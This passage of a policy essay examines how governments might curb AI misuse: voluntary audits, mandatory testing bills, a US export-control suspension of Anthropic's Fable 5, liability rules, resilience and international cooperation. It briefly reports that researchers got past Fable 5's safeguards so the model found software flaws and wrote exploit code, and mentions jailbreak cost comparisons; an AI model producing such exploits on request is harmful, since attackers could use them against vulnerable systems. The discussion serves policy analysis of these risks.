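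On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones that the companies agreed to in December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
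- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

Hiring an auditor is not the same as passing an audit, and the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish.

Several proposals would make outside checks mandatory. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) announced a bill requiring developers to put the most advanced models through a secure testing environment before deployment. Tech Policy Press (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would require two outside audits a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, so Californians could lose their existing protections. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the June order had the right structure but should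 have been mandatory.

The argument for making testing compulsory is that safeguards vary so much between companies. A requirement would change little at a company that already invites testers in, but it could change a lot at xAI. FAR.AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to jailbreak than the best-protected models. The law would also have to state what happens to a model that does badly in the tests.

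Opponents fear regulatory capture, in which an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. If an audit cost $5 million, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025% of it on the audit, but a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 10%. One answer is to exempt small companies, as California does. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a more general case for regulating large developers as organisations, rather than particular models or uses. Regulating only large developers works as long as only rich companies can build dangerous models. Because the cost of reaching any given ability keeps falling, a law based on size alone will gradually miss more of these models.

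### At release

Trump's June order rules out compulsory licences for new AI models. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from offering two new models to foreigners.

The US government used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from going abroad. They can also cover foreigners inside the United States, because showing someone a technology can count as exporting it to their country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government letter on 12 June barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

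The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit. If so, the order took a product away from its users without denying attackers anything. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but its claim is easier to check than the government's because it named the models it tested, while the letter gave no details of the security concern.

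Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

Other developers noticed, and on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that if the government punishes companies that don't comply with a programme, it is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a frequent critic of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.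 It mainly objects to the secrecy. The administration reportedly finished its framework for early access in August but didn't publish it. Officials could therefore give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company whose rival the president's family had invested in, without outsiders knowing.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to get information about the framework. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal in Britain, because AISI tests mainly American models.

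A licensing law could fix some of this. Anthropic itself wants the government to have statutory power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would let the executive temporarily restrict a model, provided it disclosed the decision, courts could review it and Congress could overturn it. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

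Such a law would need a standard for how bad a flaw has to be. Anthropic is drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. A government shouldn't let companies write the whole standard, but the standard should include the comparison with existing tools, because that comparison measures uplift.

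Court review takes time, which matters much more for open-weight models than for closed ones. A government can order a company to switch off a closed model the day after its release, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, so it would have to act before release, on test results alone. Acting that early would also be legally difficult in the United States. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

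### After a crime

Hacking and fraud are already illegal, with or without AI, and the June order creates no new offences. It tells the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. A romance scammer who uses a chatbot but never breaks into a computer still commits wire fraud, but the new priority doesn't cover them.

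The bigger problem is the number of cases. Suppose police can properly investigate 1,000 frauds a year. If criminals commit 10,000, each fraud has a 10% chance of being investigated. If AI helps them commit 50,000, the chance falls to 2%. Doubling the number of investigations would raise it only to 4%, and a longer prison sentence will do little to deter someone who doesn't expect to be caught.

Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* reports that researchers from Lancaster and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that British police lack the tools to deal with such crime effectively. The researchers spent four months interviewing people in government, industry and law enforcement in Britain and Europe. They thought criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating, especially in financial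 crime, phishing, romance scams and images of child sexual abuse. Interviews are a good way to learn what investigators can't do, though police officers have some reason to say they need more equipment.

The researchers proposed an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency (NCA), which handles serious and organised crime. It would collect data from all British police forces on how criminals use AI, work with companies to make criminal use of AI harder, and spread AI tools for disrupting gangs. The researchers also wanted a working group at Europol, the EU's police agency, and wanted police to share intelligence regularly with the people who test AI models.

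The NCA doesn't appear to have set up the taskforce. In January 2026 the Home Office announced £115 million over three years for AI in policing, including a national centre called Police.AI. This meets the call for police to use more AI, but not the call for someone to track criminals' use of it. The gap in the data is serious, because British fraud figures still have no category for AI.

Incident reporting could help because each AI company sees only its own users. A regulator that received reports from all of them could notice a gang moving from one chatbot to another. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but defines them narrowly. The Chinese spying campaign of September 2025 probably wouldn't have qualified, since nobody died and the damage seems to have been well under $1 billion. Warner's bill would create a voluntary reporting system.

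A duty to report misuse may make AI companies look less hard for it, if each case they find brings paperwork and possibly a lawsuit. To deal with this problem in aviation, the United States lets pilots report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, with some protection from penalties. Governments could give AI companies similar protection for prompt reports, and withdraw it from any company that hid something.

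Liability would make a developer pay for some of the harm its model helped to cause. New EU rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation even if a third party's actions contributed to the harm. But the rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses, so they will be of little use to someone who sent their savings to a scammer.

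Victims would often struggle to prove that the attacker couldn't have managed without the model. The largest disasters also create a different problem, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Its expected bill is

expected payment = chance of the disaster × the smaller of the damage and the company's assets

Liability suits frequent, moderate harms better than rare catastrophes, because a developer cannot pay more than it has. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million. A developer with $5 billion in assets expects to pay only $5 million, so it has too little reason to spend money on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer with more money at stake would inspect the safeguards, but insurers may not be willing to cover a risk with no history of claims.

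### Making society harder to harm

All of these measures depend on finding the developer or the criminal. Resilience, meaning society's ability to resist an attack and recover from it, also works against an unknown attacker using a foreign model.

To improve resilience, the June order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws, run by the Treasury with voluntary help from AI companies. If ten companies use their models to search the same free software for flaws, the volunteers who maintain it may get ten reports of one flaw and miss a worse one. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the searching, confirm which flaws are real and decide which to fix first.

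However, the order provides no new money, so officials have to work within existing budgets and check whether any current grants could pay for finding flaws. That will do little to replace old systems in hospitals and town halls. The EU puts more of the burden on manufacturers. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, makers of connected products must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 they must also supply security updates.

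An example with invented numbers shows the appeal of resilience. Suppose 100 attackers would each succeed. Forty use a model that a new law covers, and the law stops 90% of those, or 36. If half of the 36 switch to another model and succeed with it, the law has prevented 18 attacks. Better defences that stop 30% of all attacks would prevent 30, whichever model the attackers use, if any. The law would prevent 36, more than the defences, if no other model were good enough to switch to. But switching gets easier as open-weight models improve, and it doesn't make the defences less effective.

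One objection is that it's unfair for hospitals and taxpayers to pay to defend themselves against a product that makes other people rich. Governments could respond with a levy on large developers, though hospitals and other owners of vulnerable systems would still have to do the work. The more serious objection is that defences take years to build and can't stop everything. Good ventilation, stocks of masks and early detection of outbreaks would make a pandemic less deadly, whether it came from a weapon, an accident or nature, but some people would fall ill before any of this helped. Resilience to biological threats makes a failure of safeguards less worrying, but the safeguards are still needed.

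### Beyond the border

Developers and criminals abroad are the hardest for governments to reach. The EU can fine a Chinese company that sells to Europeans, but it can't delete every copy of that company's open-weight model. Export controls can't do that either, but Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work, though only at certain chokepoints.

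A global agreement looks distant. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MeriTalk notes that the summit's declaration stresses voluntary, industry-led measures, whereas the first such summit, at Bletchley in 2023, focused heavily on safety. In July the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where the secretary-general called for a global system. Brookings saw a widening divide between the United States and China in that summer's meetings.

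Cooperation between specialists is going better. LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026) explains that Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own institute, partly to fulfil a promise it made in Seoul in 2024 to support such institutes and links between them. Institutes can share test methods and warn each other about a dangerous model without a treaty, but they can't force a developer in a third country to do anything.

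The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, already helps police in about 80 countries obtain electronic evidence from one another, but Russia and China haven't joined. A newer United Nations convention, which countries began signing in Hanoi in October 2025, could reach further, though human rights groups fear that authoritarian governments will use it to demand data about their critics. Neither treaty can do much about a scam compound that local authorities protect.

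Rival states may find it easiest to agree on limits to biological weapons, because an epidemic would not stay in one country. Limits on computer attacks are harder to negotiate, since these governments also spy on each other's networks.

### Which measures suit which threats?

A measure that works well against one kind of misuse can be nearly useless against another.

| Threat | Measures likely to help most | What would still get through |
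|---|---|---|
| Computer break-ins | Early access for defenders, faster updates, replacement of old systems | Attacks on owners who can't update |
| Fraud | Bank checks and repayment rules, cross-border policing | Payments to countries that don't cooperate |
| Disinformation | Disclosure of who pays for political content, support for reliable reporting | Real opinions and selective facts |
| Biological weapons | Compulsory testing, power to delay a release, DNA screening, outbreak detection | Well-funded state programmes |
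| Chemical weapons | Controls on ingredients, reports of suspicious orders | States with their own chemical industry |
| Terrorist planning | Account monitoring, reports from AI companies to police | Simple attacks that need little planning |

The case for letting governments delay the release of AI models is strongest in biology. A mistake could kill a great many people, defences are slow to build, and the public loses fairly little if a chatbot refuses to discuss a few dangerous topics for some months. In computer security, a delay also holds back defenders, so governments would do better to give defenders early access and press system owners to install security fixes.

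Licensing AI models would do little to reduce fraud, since scammers can already get all the fluent writing they need from free models. Britain's rule that banks must repay scam victims works whether or not the scammer used AI.

Democratic governments have fewer good options against disinformation than against other kinds of AI misuse. They can expose foreign operations or require political advertisers to identify themselves, but a law against false statements would let officials decide what is true, and some of the best-documented propaganda comes from governments.
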